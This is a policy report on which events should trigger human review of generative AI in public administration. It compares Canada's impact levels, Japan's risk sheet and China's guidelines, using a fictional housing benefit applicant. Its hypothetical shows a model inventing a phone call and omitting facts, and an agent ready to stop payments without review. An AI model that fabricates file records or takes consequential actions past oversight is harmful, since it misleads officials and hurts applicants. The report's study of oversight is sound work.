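# Which events should force human review of generative AI in public administration

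## What a trigger for human review is

A trigger for human review is an event or condition that obliges a government agency to have a person check the output of generative AI (software that composes text in response to an instruction), before or after that output takes effect. A refusal, a complaint or a contradiction in the file can be a trigger. Agencies use generative AI to summarise case files, draft letters and decisions, answer the public's questions and sometimes carry out tasks. Their rules sometimes require a person to check the result, but they differ on when.

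Reviewers can only correct what reaches them. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, oversight therefore depends partly on which outputs an agency sends to its reviewers, and appointing competent people does not settle which ones to send. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists among its open questions when to call in a human and which cases should come first.

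### One application, from form to letter

Joan Pell, who is fictional, applies to her city for housing benefit. On her form she reports an income of €1,400 a month, but her payslips show €1,900 for January and February. She explains in a handwritten note that she worked overtime in those two months, that the overtime has stopped, and that her nephew has lived with her since New Year. The income limit is €1,600 for a person living alone and €2,100 for a household of two. She qualifies on either income figure if the city counts her nephew as part of her household.

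The city's language model summarizes the file. The summary gives her income as €1,900, leaves out the nephew, and adds a telephone call in which she confirmed that the overtime continues, though the file has no record of one. The model then recommends a refusal and drafts a courteous letter with the reasons and the complaints address. Finally, an AI agent (a system that carries out steps with software tools) is ready to enter the refusal and stop her provisional payments.

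The city could make a person look at any of these points:

- before launch, when it decides whether a language model may handle housing benefit at all
- when the file arrives, because the form and the payslips disagree
- when the summary is ready, before anyone relies on it
- at the recommendation, because it is a refusal
- at the letter, before it goes out
- at the agent's last step, before the payments stop
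- after the letter, if Joan Pell objects
- months later, if her case turns up in a sample that auditors draw

Public bodies already have most of what a trigger for human review needs. The digital team of the UK's housing ministry worked with nine councils on a prototype that answers questions about a homelessness case and drafts the applicant's housing plan. Housing officers must review, edit and approve everything it produces before they use it (MHCLG Digital, *Cutting admin, not corners*, 2026). The UK's education department has a tool that drafts replies to the public, and staff check each draft when they accept it and again when they paste it into an email (DfE, *Correspondence Drafter* record). In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues tested a model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims, which officials can edit or delete (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*,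 2026).

The two British tools don't need a trigger for human review, because an official checks every output. That gets harder as volume grows. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, acknowledges in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that checking every automated decision in real time is often impractical in areas such as welfare. An agency that can't check every decision has to choose which ones to review.

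### What counts as review

Human review means that a person with authority to change the result examines an AI output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, applies a similar test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must have the discretion to alter the decision, understand the system's limits and risks, and take into account the data behind the result. An official who reads only the summary of Joan Pell's file would struggle to meet the last condition.

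*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes in "oversight" the work of developers who monitor a system's performance over weeks and retrain it, and of compliance officers who enforce the rules. Review of individual outputs is one layer of oversight, and it takes three forms.

Approval before release happens while the letter is still a draft. The ICO calls this human involvement and wants it before the agency applies the decision to anyone. The version sent must also be the one that was approved. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, recounts how a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a clean version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. The same thing could happen when someone copies text by hand from a drafting tool into an email.

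Reconsideration after a complaint starts when the person affected asks for someone to review a decision that software has already made. The ICO calls this "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) and says the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The person affected therefore has to spot the mistake, which means reading the decision letter, doubting it and writing back.

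Agencies can also review a sample of decisions. Magesh and colleagues describe how quality teams in Colorado's unemployment system review a random selection each quarter, separately from any appeal to a judge. An agency can use a sample to estimate how often it makes mistakes, but this does nothing for people whose cases are not selected, and it usually comes too late even for those whose cases are. The ICO does not count spot checks as human involvement, because some decisions are never checked, or as human intervention, because the person affected did not ask for them.

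### Three levels

Triggers also differ in what sets them off. An agency or a law sets a system-level trigger once for a whole system or use, usually before launch. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, points out that under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk and require human oversight. If Joan Pell applied for housing benefit in an EU city, that duty would exist before she filled in her form.

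Facts in one person's file, or in one output, set off a case-level trigger. Here, the gap between €1,400 and €1,900 sets it off. In a nearly identical example, the EDPS says a welfare system should alert an official, and hand over control where necessary, if income records conflict with the income the applicant declared.

An action-level trigger fires when an agent is about to take a particular step, such as stopping the provisional payments. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks organisations that use agents to define checkpoints where a human must give approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Older designs had less need of this level because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, they assumed that a system classifies something and a human receives the classification. When an agent stops a payment, the first person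 to see the result may be the one who has lost the money. Designers cannot foresee every such moment, so *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes review points that designers fix in advance from requests that arise while the agent runs, for instance because its behaviour looks unusual or its costs are rising.

A trigger at one level can replace a trigger at another. Suppose the city wants to protect only the applicants whom a wrong decision would hurt badly. The ICO's draft guidance allows this only if the city is confident it can tell those applicants apart from the rest. Otherwise, the city should apply the safeguards to every decision, which in effect replaces a case-level trigger with a system-level one.

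At any level, the agency has to decide what happens to the case while it waits for a reviewer. GovInsider's opinion article *The human-review queue is the next digital divide* proposes that adverse consequences should normally pause until the review takes place. Without a rule like this, Joan Pell could be unable to pay her rent while her case waits in a queue, even if the trigger fired correctly.

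### Six grounds, and who has to notice them

A trigger needs a reason to fire, and somebody or something has to detect that the reason is present.

| Ground | In Joan Pell's case | Who or what has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how much harm a wrong result would do and how hard it would be to undo | A refusal, and an end to payments | Officials, who list the serious outcomes in advance; software then matches cases to the list |
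| Affected rights: the result settles a legal right or status | Her entitlement to housing benefit | Lawyers and policy staff, before launch |
| Uncertainty: a measured sign that a particular output may be wrong | Two income figures that disagree | Software, since no official has read the file yet |
| Novelty: how far a case, or a change to the system, departs from what the agency tested | A child in a relative's care, if the tests had none; a new version of the model | Software that compares the case with the test cases; for a new version, the staff who install it |
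| Request by the person affected | Her complaint | Joan Pell |
| Random selection | Her file number comes up | Nobody, once staff have set up the draw |

The stakes are easy to detect for some outcomes. *AllotNet* proposes that a system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Software can apply this rule without judging anything, because the output shows whether a case was refused. But the same refusal can cause one household slight discomfort and leave another without a home. To tell these cases apart, an agency needs facts about the person, which may be in an unread letter. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has software that searches incoming post for such facts and gives officials a shortlist of people who may be vulnerable, with a reference to each scanned letter, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* record. The tool plays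 no part in decisions on entitlement.

The rights ground applies regardless of the size of the loss. Under the ICO's draft guidance, approving or refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and on that reading, refusing someone ten euros a month qualifies just as refusing a thousand does. This makes the ground simple to administer, but nearly every decision a benefits office makes will meet it.

Uncertainty is the trigger that people most hope software can detect. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer difficult cases to a human, because even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for doing so. Measures of uncertainty can also mislead. *Beyond accuracy* reports an experiment that used scores to decide which outputs a person should see, but cautions that the scores describe the routing procedure and are not a validated measure of confidence in the answer. In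 the Pell case, comparing income figures would catch the payslips but miss the nephew.

A request seems to be the trigger that takes the least work for the agency, because the applicant is the one who has to notice the mistake. She can do that only if the decision letter is specific enough. If it says "your income exceeds the limit", she may assume that the city counted her overtime and not request a review, but if it says "the limit for a household of one", she will see immediately that the city got her household size wrong. The ICO's safeguards therefore require an agency to explain the particular decision and its reasons, and to tell the person how to challenge it.

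The advantage of random selection over the other five grounds is that it does not depend on anyone having guessed in advance what an error would look like, so it can find missed errors, meaning wrong outputs that no other trigger flags. But a small sample may include few people from any one group, and the EDPS notes that errors can go unseen if a system does worse for some groups than others. The EDPS recommends representative samples, with closer scrutiny where risk is high or confidence is low.

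### Why text is harder to check than a score

An older kind of system might have given Joan Pell a score, say 0.72 for the likelihood that she qualifies. Even though the score is opaque, an agency can set a threshold on it and compare a thousand past scores with what turned out to be right. The agency can't do either with a page of prose.

Generative AI output reads well whether or not it is right. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts associated grammatical errors, missing words and choppy flow with human writers, and an absence of mistakes with AI. People treat rough writing as a warning sign, but a model's errors come in smooth prose. Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel found 39 discrepancies by obtaining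 an independent transcript and comparing the two, and reading the false one more closely would not have helped much.

Checking each claim in a summary against the file won't reveal what the summary left out. To find the nephew, the official has to read the whole file and decide what matters in it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Most measurements of omissions come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record does not support. In another evaluation it cites, the gap was smaller, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Benefits offices have less data, but omissions have been found there too. Social Security Scotland's *FOI 202500478412 Document 3* records that testers asked a chatbot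 two similar questions about a child payment. Both answers needed the steps for kinship care, but one left them out.

Using a second model to search does not solve this by itself. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes, one intact and one with a planted flaw, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would give 0.5. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Human readers may not share this weakness, since the paper also cites a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

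The invented telephone call in Joan Pell's summary also has a close parallel. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI note-takers recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. Readers expect to find such an entry in a consultation note, so only someone who checks the source will discover that nothing there supports it.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

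A trigger can send the right output to the right official and still achieve nothing if the review suffers from automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of this "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Rubber-stamping means approving AI output as a formality, with no real chance of changing it. While automation bias concerns the reviewer's judgement, rubber-stamping often comes from how the agency has arranged the job, and even a sceptical official will do it if given only forty seconds per case.

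Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows how human review can become a formality. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper look, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Extra triggers do not fix this problem and can make it worse. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or leave too little time.

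## Canada: the level of impact decides before launch

An agency can limit approval requests by deciding once, before launch, whether a system's decisions need a person, as Canada's federal government does. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the total score places the system at one of four levels. A person must make the final decision in every case at Levels III and IV, while the software may decide alone at Levels I and II.

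The Secretariat writes administrative rules for the whole federal government. The directive took effect in 2019 and applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

### Which generative AI tools it covers

The directive applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department can't escape it by having an official make the final decision. The scope guide gives examples on both sides of the line:

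| Inside the directive | Outside it |
|---|---|
| A summary of a client's information for officers who decide eligibility | An AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Software that recommends approving or denying a benefit | Software that applies a clear age limit from a regulation |
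| A pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients | A test on sample data |

If Joan Pell had applied to a Canadian federal department, the directive would cover the summary of her file and the recommendation to refuse her. It is less clear whether it would cover her letter, because the guide excludes "drafting documents" as long as the drafting doesn't affect anyone's rights. A department could argue that a model which only words an official's decision is out of scope.

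The chatbot example also leaves a gap, because someone whom a chatbot sends to the wrong page may never apply, and then there is no administrative decision to review. For tools like this, departments have a separate federal guide on generative AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) tells them to read both that guide and the directive before they adopt AI. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* page also lists newer direction on AI agents.

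### From answers to a score

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result. The current version has 65 questions about risk, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page divides into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
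|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility, duration) | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails or protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 60 of those points (80%) gets 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

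Suppose a department's system scores 99 risk points, or 59% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the department also earns 60 points for its precautions, the score falls to 84, or 50%, and the system drops to Level II, where that requirement no longer applies. This may be reasonable if the precautions prevent wrong decisions, but the department can earn some of those points by holding consultations, which don't involve checking individual files.

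The weights also limit how much the stakes count, so severe and irreversible harm does not by itself guarantee that a person decides. A system with the maximum score in both the impact and decision areas, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system with such grave effects would almost certainly score higher, because it would use personal data and probably serve vulnerable people.

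Departments that don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. They therefore get no credit for precautions they can't confirm, but unknown risks also get the lowest score, so a poorly understood system could end up at a lower level than a well-understood one. The second assessment before launch should correct some of this if the department has learned the answers by then.

### The four levels

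The directive's April 2023 text describes the typical effects of a decision at each level and sets out who must be involved.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; "reversible and brief" | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; "likely reversible and short-term" | Software may | No special approval |
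| III | 51–75% | High; "difficult to reverse" and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; "irreversible and perpetual" | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The text says only that decisions at a given level will "often" have these effects. The level therefore describes the usual effects on the people a system deals with, and some of them will fare worse.

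Between 50% and 51%, the requirement jumps from no review of individual decisions to a human decision in every case. No level requires a department to have a person decide only the difficult cases.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The government published a revised directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which contains the proposals for that review, kept the line between Levels II and III but described the human role more fully above and below it. The section numbers cited in later guidance don't match the proposals, so the adopted wording may differ in places. According to the Secretariat's current page on the assessment, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

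For Levels III and IV, the 2023 text required "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a person. An official could arguably meet that requirement by glancing at a recommendation and signing it. The proposal added that people review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them, which is much closer to human review.

For Levels I and II, the proposal still let the system decide without direct human involvement, but added that people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions. This power to override does not trigger review, because nobody has to open any particular file.

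Two other proposals matter more to the people affected. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. They would also have to ensure that ways to challenge a decision are "timely, effective, and easy to access". In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat presented the record-keeping duty as a protection for people with disabilities, whom a system built around typical clients may serve badly.

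AIGS Canada wanted the review to go further. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. The group took nuclear power and aviation as its models.

### Changes that force a new assessment

A level doesn't last for ever. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule, and a significant change to a system requires a new one. This is a novelty trigger at system level. The scope guide counts these changes as significant:

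- an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities or functioning
- a change in the population of clients it affects
- its use for a related or a different service, including by another department

Regular maintenance, security patches and a move to another host don't count. Retraining the model doesn't count either, unless it significantly affects how the system functions or analyses cases.

That exception is hard to apply to generative AI. When a supplier replaces a language model with a newer version, the department can't tell from the version number whether summaries will leave out different facts, so it has to test the new version to know whether the change is significant. The guide doesn't mention changes to a model's instructions either, though adding a sentence such as "keep the summary under 200 words" could cause a summary to leave out Joan Pell's nephew.

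A department has to reassess a system when it makes a change itself, such as extending the system from single applicants to families. If more applicants start taking in relatives' children, the software and the programme stay the same, so this trigger does not apply, and the department would have to pick up the change through its monitoring or at the next scheduled review.

### A pay assistant at Level II

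Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles pay for federal employees, had a backlog of unresolved pay cases. It built a prototype AI assistant to give its compensation agents advice and information so that they could close cases faster. The assistant's listed capabilities include content generation. The department published the assistant's impact score in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

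The assistant scored 54 points on the risk questions. The precautions earned enough points for the 15% deduction, which lowered the score to about 46. That put it at Level II on the version of the questionnaire then in use.

For a Level II system, the department normally has to consult at least one qualified expert, such as an academic or a specialist from another public body. Under the Government of Canada's (2025) guidance on peer review, the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. It must also analyse how the system could affect different groups, tell clients that it uses automation, and give its reasons to anyone it denies a benefit or service.

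The expert reviews the system, but the directive doesn't oblige anyone to check the assistant's advice about a particular employee. Compensation agents see that advice because the department designed the tool to help them, and they would also see it at Level I. If the department later wanted the assistant to settle simple cases alone, it would have to do a new assessment, but a second Level II result would allow it to go ahead.

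According to the Government of Canada (2024), the assistant was first assessed in April 2024 for testing with synthetic data. Public Services and Procurement Canada reassessed it in August because testing had moved to production data, which meant real employees' pay records. In the second version, the score for precautions rose from 37 to 38, while the risk score stayed at 54 and the final score at 46.

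### The unusual person in a Level II system

If Joan Pell's application went to a Level II system that decides alone, and the system left out her nephew and refused her, no official would see the file, because the department would have decided against human review before she applied. Most people whom the system wrongly refuses lose a moderate sum for a short time and get it back, but Pell has a child in her care and can't pay the rent without the benefit.

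Defenders of the design can point out that, under Level II rules, she receives an explanation of the main factors behind the refusal, and the department must tell her how to challenge it. They can also point out that the department monitors outcomes, so if the system keeps refusing people who care for relatives' children, staff should eventually notice and fix it.

These protections work well enough when a mistake is small and easy to undo. If she loses fifty dollars and gets it back three weeks later, it is hard to argue that an official should have read every file to prevent the loss. But recourse starts only if she complains, and neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 proposal keeps her payments going while she waits for an answer. Monitoring helps later applicants more than it helps her. It can also miss errors at this level, because officials who rarely look at individual decisions rarely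 override any, so a short list of overrides is weak evidence that the system is accurate.

A fixed level has two advantages over the triggers Germany and Finland use, which depend on facts in one file. It doesn't rely on software to detect that a case is unusual, and the software in her case failed to detect the nephew. It is also public, so anyone can look up a system's assessment and object to its level, whereas outsiders would struggle to inspect a threshold in a department's code.

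Sending more people to an official may also make unusual applicants wait longer than everyone else. Canada's immigration department is the heaviest user of the assessment, with nearly half of those published, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Since October 2022, it has used a model to pick out simple applications from visitors already in the country and find them eligible, and to sort the rest into groups for processing, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note*. The Canadian Bar Association reports that the Auditor General told the department to examine differences in processing times that its automation tools had caused, and to move more resources to complex cases that need manual work.

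Veterans Affairs Canada's Claim Summary Tool condenses the medical and service records in first applications for two disability benefits, and an employee makes every final decision. If the summary supports approval, the employee can approve the claim without reading all the documents. Otherwise, the employee must read the entire file before deciding, according to the department's *Claim Summary Tool* page.

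This rule would probably have protected Joan Pell. The summary left out her nephew and pointed to a refusal, so an official would have had to open the file, which contains the handwritten note that mentions him. The rule needs no measure of uncertainty or list of unusual circumstances, and officials spend their time on the people who stand to lose.

It offers less protection against errors that favour the applicant. If a summary omits a record that counts against a claim, the employee may approve the claim without seeing that record. The summaries link to the original documents, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record, but the links don't show what a summary left out. If employees rely on the summary to set the amount of an award, an omission could also reduce the award without causing a refusal. Veterans Affairs Canada reports that it compared decisions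 made with and without the tool and found the summaries accurate, but its public answers give no error rate.

The directive allows departments to adopt such a rule at Level II, but on this evidence it should require them to. Recourse and monitoring are a fair substitute for review when the loss is small, but a full reading before a refusal takes effect would protect people whose losses are larger than the average.

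## Japan and China: rules written for generative AI in offices

Canada's directive covers software that contributes to decisions, so a tool that only drafts an official's letter may fall outside it. Japan and China have written rules for generative AI itself, and these rules also apply when staff use it to draft a document or search old files.

The Digital Agency's guideline *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (DS-920, 2026) sets Japan's rules for how ministries buy and use generative AI. The government issued it in May 2025 and revised it on 12 June 2026, and the revision took effect on 1 September. National ministries must follow it, except for systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information. Local authorities may use it as a reference, so a Japanese city that received Joan Pell's application would not have to follow it.

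### Three questions

Japan's assessment sheet is much shorter than Canada's questionnaire. It has three questions, which a ministry answers while planning a use of generative AI.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| A. What work is the system for? | 1. Work in which a faulty output could have serious effects<br>2. Other work |
| B. Who will use it? | 1. The general public<br>2. Specific outsiders who can judge the output<br>3. Staff of several ministries<br>4. Staff of one ministry |
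| C. Does someone judge the output before use? | 1. No<br>2. Yes |

Serious work under question A includes work that greatly affects people's basic rights or safety, affects their life, health or property, or could badly damage a company's business. It also includes sensitive policy fields, work requiring a professional qualification, and work that the government must be able to explain especially well. Answer A1 leads directly to a high-risk rating. In the guideline's example, an AI error changes the result of an administrative procedure and a company has to stop operating. A refusal of housing benefit would also fall into this category.

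For other work, the ministry goes on to question B. A tool for the general public seems to count as high-risk whatever the answer to C, since the first version of the sheet rated such tools high and the revision moved only expert outsiders out of that group. For all other users, the rating depends on C. The use is low-risk if someone judges the output and high-risk if nobody does. The guideline's example of an unchecked use is software that automatically answers a ministry's incoming emails, which is rated high-risk even though the work is minor and only one ministry uses the software.

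Another example stretches the meaning of "judging the output". Registered users of a website use an AI search tool to find public services that suit them, and the tool leads them to the official page for the procedure. The guideline classes these users as outsiders who can judge the output, counts the output as judged, and rates the risk as low. The example mentions no official, so the citizen seems to be the one judging. She can tell when a page is irrelevant, but the output gives her no way to tell that the tool has left out a benefit she qualifies for.

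The sheet only suggests a rating. Each ministry's Chief AI Officer (CAIO), a senior official, makes the final decision and should also consider how the system works in practice, for instance whether users can easily look up the sources behind an answer. A change-marked copy of the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) shows that the CAIO had to base the decision on the sheet in 2025, but now consults it as one of several things.

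### What a high rating sets off

If a use is probably high-risk, the CAIO reports it to the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board, a group of experts from inside and outside government. The Digital Agency acts as its secretariat. The report describes the project's purpose, the measures against risk and the plans for maintaining quality once the system is running. The board assesses the project and gives advice.

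The guideline gives the board no veto, and a high rating doesn't require the ministry to have anyone check outputs. The ministry with the automatic email replies could report them, hear the board's advice and keep sending them unchecked. A high rating in Japan triggers a review of the project, whereas in Canada a person must make every final decision when a system is rated Level III. The Japanese government promises to support high-risk projects that could improve public administration, as long as ministries manage the risks.

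After launch, a ministry must still report a system that becomes high-risk because circumstances have changed, or one in which it later discovers generative AI. The board also receives an overview of each ministry's systems about once a quarter and can demand a report on any project, including one that the ministry rated low-risk. This is a useful safeguard because the CAIO is responsible for both promoting AI in the ministry and rating its risks.

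Two other duties apply whatever the rating. Officials must check that the output is still good enough before they release a major model update, or a model after large-scale retraining, to users. This novelty trigger is firmer than Canada's, which exempts most retraining.

The other duty falls on every employee who uses generative AI. Under the Digital Agency's template for ministries' internal rules, employees must check the accuracy and factual basis of an output as far as necessary, depending on the risk. They must correct or delete problematic wording, and if in doubt they should not use the output. In principle, a person examines everything that staff produce with AI. But "as far as necessary" lets a busy employee decide whether to read the source documents or only the draft.

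### What was wrong with the first version

The 2025 sheet had four questions. In January 2026, the board's secretariat listed the sheet's faults in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026). It presented draft changes in March in the agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026).

| Fault in the 2025 logic | Change | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential or personal data could lead to a high rating even if the ministry controlled access properly | The question about data is gone; access controls and other safeguards are compulsory instead | Lower |
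| Local government staff and companies counted as the general public | Outsiders who can judge the output count like ministry staff | Lower |
| Tools shared by several ministries could get a higher rating than tools in one ministry | Both get the same rating | Lower |
| Unchecked output could be low-risk if one ministry used it for minor work, although nobody knew what agents might do there | Unchecked output is always high-risk | Higher |
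| Harm to companies was missing from the list of serious effects | The list includes it | Higher |
| The sheet referred to "negligence" without making clear whose | It now refers to defects in the AI's output | Clearer |

Removing the question about data makes sense for this purpose. An official who reads a draft can correct a wrong figure but can't undo a leak, and access controls protect against leaks better than review does.

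Two of the other relaxations depend on trusting the people who use the system. The secretariat argued that ministry staff are trained and must follow rules, so it makes little difference whether they work in one ministry or several. It applied similar reasoning to outsiders who know the subject or the risks of AI. Neither paper offers evidence of how many errors such people catch.

According to the January paper, planners could previously tick "undecided at the planning stage", and the flowchart treated that like the riskiest answer. The revision also removed this option. Planners must now answer on their current assumptions, so a team that hasn't yet found anyone to check the output can answer that someone will. It is a pity to lose the old rule, because it was more cautious than Canada's, which gives unknown answers the lowest score.

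After the public commented on the draft, the board considered another version in writing on 30 April (Digital Agency, *The 4th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, 2026).

### Agents

The guideline's detailed rules cover systems that take in text or speech and produce text, images or speech. The revision sets hardly any specific duties for agents, on the grounds that these duties depend on how ministries come to use them. Since 1 July 2026, however, the reporting system has included agents, so CAIOs must keep track of them, report the high-risk ones to the board and deal with serious incidents.

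The main exception is for systems that let employees build their own agents. The ministry must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging the output, or require employees to report such agents to the CAIO before using them. Employees can report directly or through the officials who run the system.

This is one of the most precise triggers in the guideline because it names both the event and the person who has to act, but it applies only once. If the CAIO raises no objection, the agent could change a thousand records without further human review. DS-920 has no trigger for individual actions, even for ending somebody's payments.

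### Parliamentary answers and a chatbot

Gennai is the Japanese government's own generative AI system, which runs on a closed network. In May 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house of parliament, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai." According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, staff prepare a draft with Gennai and check the facts, and the minister reviews and approves the final text. About 180,000 of the government's roughly 290,000 general civil servants were taking part in a trial.

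On the assessment sheet, the risk rating for drafting a parliamentary answer depends on the subject. If a member of parliament asks how much time AI saves, the work is probably minor (A2), staff of several ministries use the tool (B3), and people check the draft (C2), so the use is low-risk. A question about defence falls in a sensitive policy field (A1), so the use is probably high-risk even if the same people check the draft just as carefully. A ministry that treats "parliamentary answers" as a single use would have to choose one rating for both.

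A ministry's chatbot that answers citizens without anyone checking its answers is high-risk, whatever they ask. If it tells people whether they qualify for a benefit, an error could cost them money, which falls under A1. If it only gives opening hours, the work is minor, but the chatbot is still high-risk because nobody checks its answers.

The high rating sends the project to the board. Because the public uses the chatbot, the ministry should also, as a rule, require its supplier to make AI output recognisable as such and to limit discriminatory answers. But the chatbot can still answer without a person checking first. The Digital Agency's January paper lists points for the terms of use of such services, including that users need to check the output and that the operator doesn't guarantee its accuracy. This leaves the review to citizens, who probably asked the chatbot because they didn't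 know the answer.

The ministry might also get a lower risk rating by requiring people to register and making every answer lead to an official page. The chatbot would then look much like the search tool that the guideline rates low-risk.

### A rating that assumes review works

Suppose the ministry with the automatic email replies starts requiring an employee to approve each reply. The rating falls from high to low, although the model makes as many mistakes as before. If the employee receives 400 drafts a day and spends twenty seconds on each, the answer to question C is still yes.

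The low rating is based on the assumption that the checking works, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will find out whether it does. The ministry no longer has to report the project to the board as high-risk, and the guideline's instructions for system audits give priority to the measures at high-risk systems.

Japan limits the harm from relying on planned checks by letting them lower the rating only for minor work. If an error could have serious effects, the use is probably high-risk however many people read the output. Canada's deduction for precautions has no such limit. But planners in Japan decide what counts as minor before launch, and office tools are rarely used only for their original purpose. An email assistant first used to confirm appointments may later be used to explain to applicants why their claims were late. The ministry would then have to revise the rating, but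 only if someone noticed the change.

A ministry can't measure a review that hasn't started, so at the planning stage it has to assume how well the review will work. Six months after launch, it could know how often reviewers change a draft and whether they catch mistakes. The guideline tells officials to monitor quality, for example by sampling the system's logs and surveying users, but it doesn't tell them to measure how many errors the reviewers miss. A low rating that depends on question C should expire after a few months unless the ministry can show that its reviewers find errors.

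The government's incident figures can't fill this gap. The Digital Agency's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 every ministry was using generative AI and none had reported a "risk case", the guideline's term for a serious AI-related problem. The checks may be working, but a ministry whose staff approved every draft unread might also report no cases, because nobody would have noticed any.

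### China: models in a supporting role

China's main text is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in October 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. It is meant as a "basic reference" for government departments at all levels, including cities and counties, though many of its sentences are worded as duties. It describes thirteen uses, from answering the public's questions and drafting documents to recommending how to handle law enforcement cases.

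The guidelines require departments to keep large models in a "supportive" role but don't define the term. In most of the thirteen uses, the model suggests something to staff, who presumably decide. But one use is to sort incoming documents, calls and work orders automatically and send them to the right place, so a supportive role doesn't guarantee that a person sees every output. If the software sends an urgent complaint to the wrong office, the person who complained may wait for weeks, even though the software made no formal decision.

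Before launch, departments must test the model's algorithms, generated content, functions and connected data, and fix any problems they find. For common uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, they should choose only market-tested products that the supplier has registered with the regulator.

Once a system serves the public or companies, departments must strictly apply a procedure for reviewing its content. They can choose from several measures, depending on the use and their technical means:

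- review by a person
- automatic controls on the text as the model generates it
- comparison of the answers of several models

A department can therefore comply without anyone reading the output. A chatbot that replies in real time would almost have to rely on the automatic measures. Comparing models' outputs may catch invented facts, but the tests by Fox and colleagues suggest it would miss many omissions.

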